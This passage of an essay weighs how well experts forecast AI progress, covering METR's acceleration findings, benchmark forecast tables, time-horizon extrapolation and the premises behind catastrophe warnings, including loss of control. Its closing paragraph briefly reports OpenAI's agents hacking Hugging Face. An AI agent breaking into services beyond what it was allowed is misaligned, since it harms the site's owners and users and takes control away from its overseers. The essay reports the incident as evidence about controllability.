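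On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. The estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

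In these cases, careful people who assumed rapid progress and had better data also guessed too low. This makes it harder to dismiss the skeptics' surprise as a result of their skepticism.

### Forecasts that were too fast

They sometimes guessed too high as well. At the end of 2024, a group called AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress over the following year. The 421 who answered were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with what happened:

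| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
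| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |

Cotra came third in this contest, even though she overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated revenue. A year later, her forecasts for capabilities were too low.

The clearest missed forecast of fast progress was about how far the first reasoning models would generalize. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) recalled that people in the industry had hoped training on mathematics and code would also make models better at messier work, such as booking a flight or organizing an event. By late 2025 that had mostly not happened. Over the year, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI from July 2031 to November 2033. Better coding agents then revived the optimism, and by July Wiblin's own expected date had moved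 about a year closer again.

Some predictions in the *AI 2027* scenario also ran ahead of events. The AI Futures Project found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because the group had revised its estimate for early 2025. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario, but its revenue grew slightly faster.

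Ramez Naam described a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used company data to estimate the length of real task that models complete 80% of the time, and put it at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He concluded that *AI 2027* had overestimated that length by a factor of more than 100. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustments. *AI 2027* also relied on METR's time estimates, which come from people new to the code, and a specialist might finish some tasks ten times faster. That could explain part of the gap, but not a factor of 100. The *AI 2027* team had expected reality to run somewhat behind their scenario.

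Skeptics have had some successes. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra asked Narayanan whether an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would change his view, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. "That would be super convincing," he replied, but he said he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone could make an agent that reliable. In her August review, Cotra judged that an AI-planned wedding for 100 guests was still far off because of poor reliability and judgment. This is unusually good evidence for a skeptic because Narayanan accepted the test beforehand, and Cotra, who proposed it and expected faster progress than he did, reported the result.

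METR's newest results show a similar weakness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks. He and Narayanan had reported that weakness in August, so readers can check his claim against their earlier report.

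Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027, one of the boldest forecasts, is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6%, using its own definition of powerful AI.

### Whether the pace will last

Experts have often underestimated AI, but that alone does not show that they are underestimating it now, because a forecaster who was too low can raise the next forecast. Cotra's errors, for example, changed direction from one year to the next. Repeated errors in the same direction, like those of Steinhardt's superforecasters, are better evidence of a lasting bias.

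The claim that progress will stay fast also depends on whatever made it fast continuing, and part of that was money. Joy (2024), in *Humans are struggling to understand LLM Progress*, suggested that people had misjudged how much investors would spend as well as what the technology could do. Wiblin expects that by about 2032 AI will be using so much of the world's chips and electricity that developers can no longer expand by taking them from other industries.

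A slowdown could come sooner. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Fable 5.2's record score in November is evidence that the slowdown had not begun. METR saw no major obstacle to Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

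Extrapolating a time horizon also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in late 2024, so some of the growth that astonished people in those years was relatively easy to achieve. The later rise to 16 hours was entirely in the harder range.

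Finally, anyone who expects fast progress on all kinds of work has to assume that gains on tasks a program can check will spread to tasks it can't. In July, 80,000 Hours called how much they will spread one of the main unresolved questions about AGI. It had found no measurements of whether the gap between clean and messy tasks was growing or shrinking.

### From fast progress to catastrophe

Warnings of catastrophe depend on further premises. AI systems would have to become able to cause irreversible harm. They would also have to pursue aims their makers did not intend, or people would have to misuse them, and safeguards and institutions would have to fail. A critic's surprise that AI can write a proof or a program has little bearing on most of these premises. Fast progress matters mainly because it would leave less time to prepare for dangerous abilities.

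Cotra treated these questions separately in her January forecasts. She gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI systems by then. Those figures imply that, even if AI did automate the research, the chance of losing control within the year was at most about one in twenty. Her estimate for losing control is so low partly because the deadline is short, and she warned that it did not cover later years.

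After Opus 4.6, she raised her forecast for time horizons fourfold but kept the 10%. She wrote that she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon". She had lost a reason to think full automation was far away, but had not gained one to think it was near. In August she again said that the early milestones did not require her to automatically raise her odds of extreme outcomes.

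Accurate benchmark forecasts are also weak support for a forecaster's warnings about AI. Three quarters of the people in AI Digest's survey saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and respondents as a group forecast most benchmarks well. But those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later. A year of accurate forecasts is therefore not enough to tell whose dates were right, let alone whether the machines would be dangerous.

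Evidence about how AI systems behave bears on the warnings more directly. Soon after 80,000 Hours recorded its July episode, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That incident is a better reason to doubt that companies can control their agents than critics' admissions that the agents have become good at programming.
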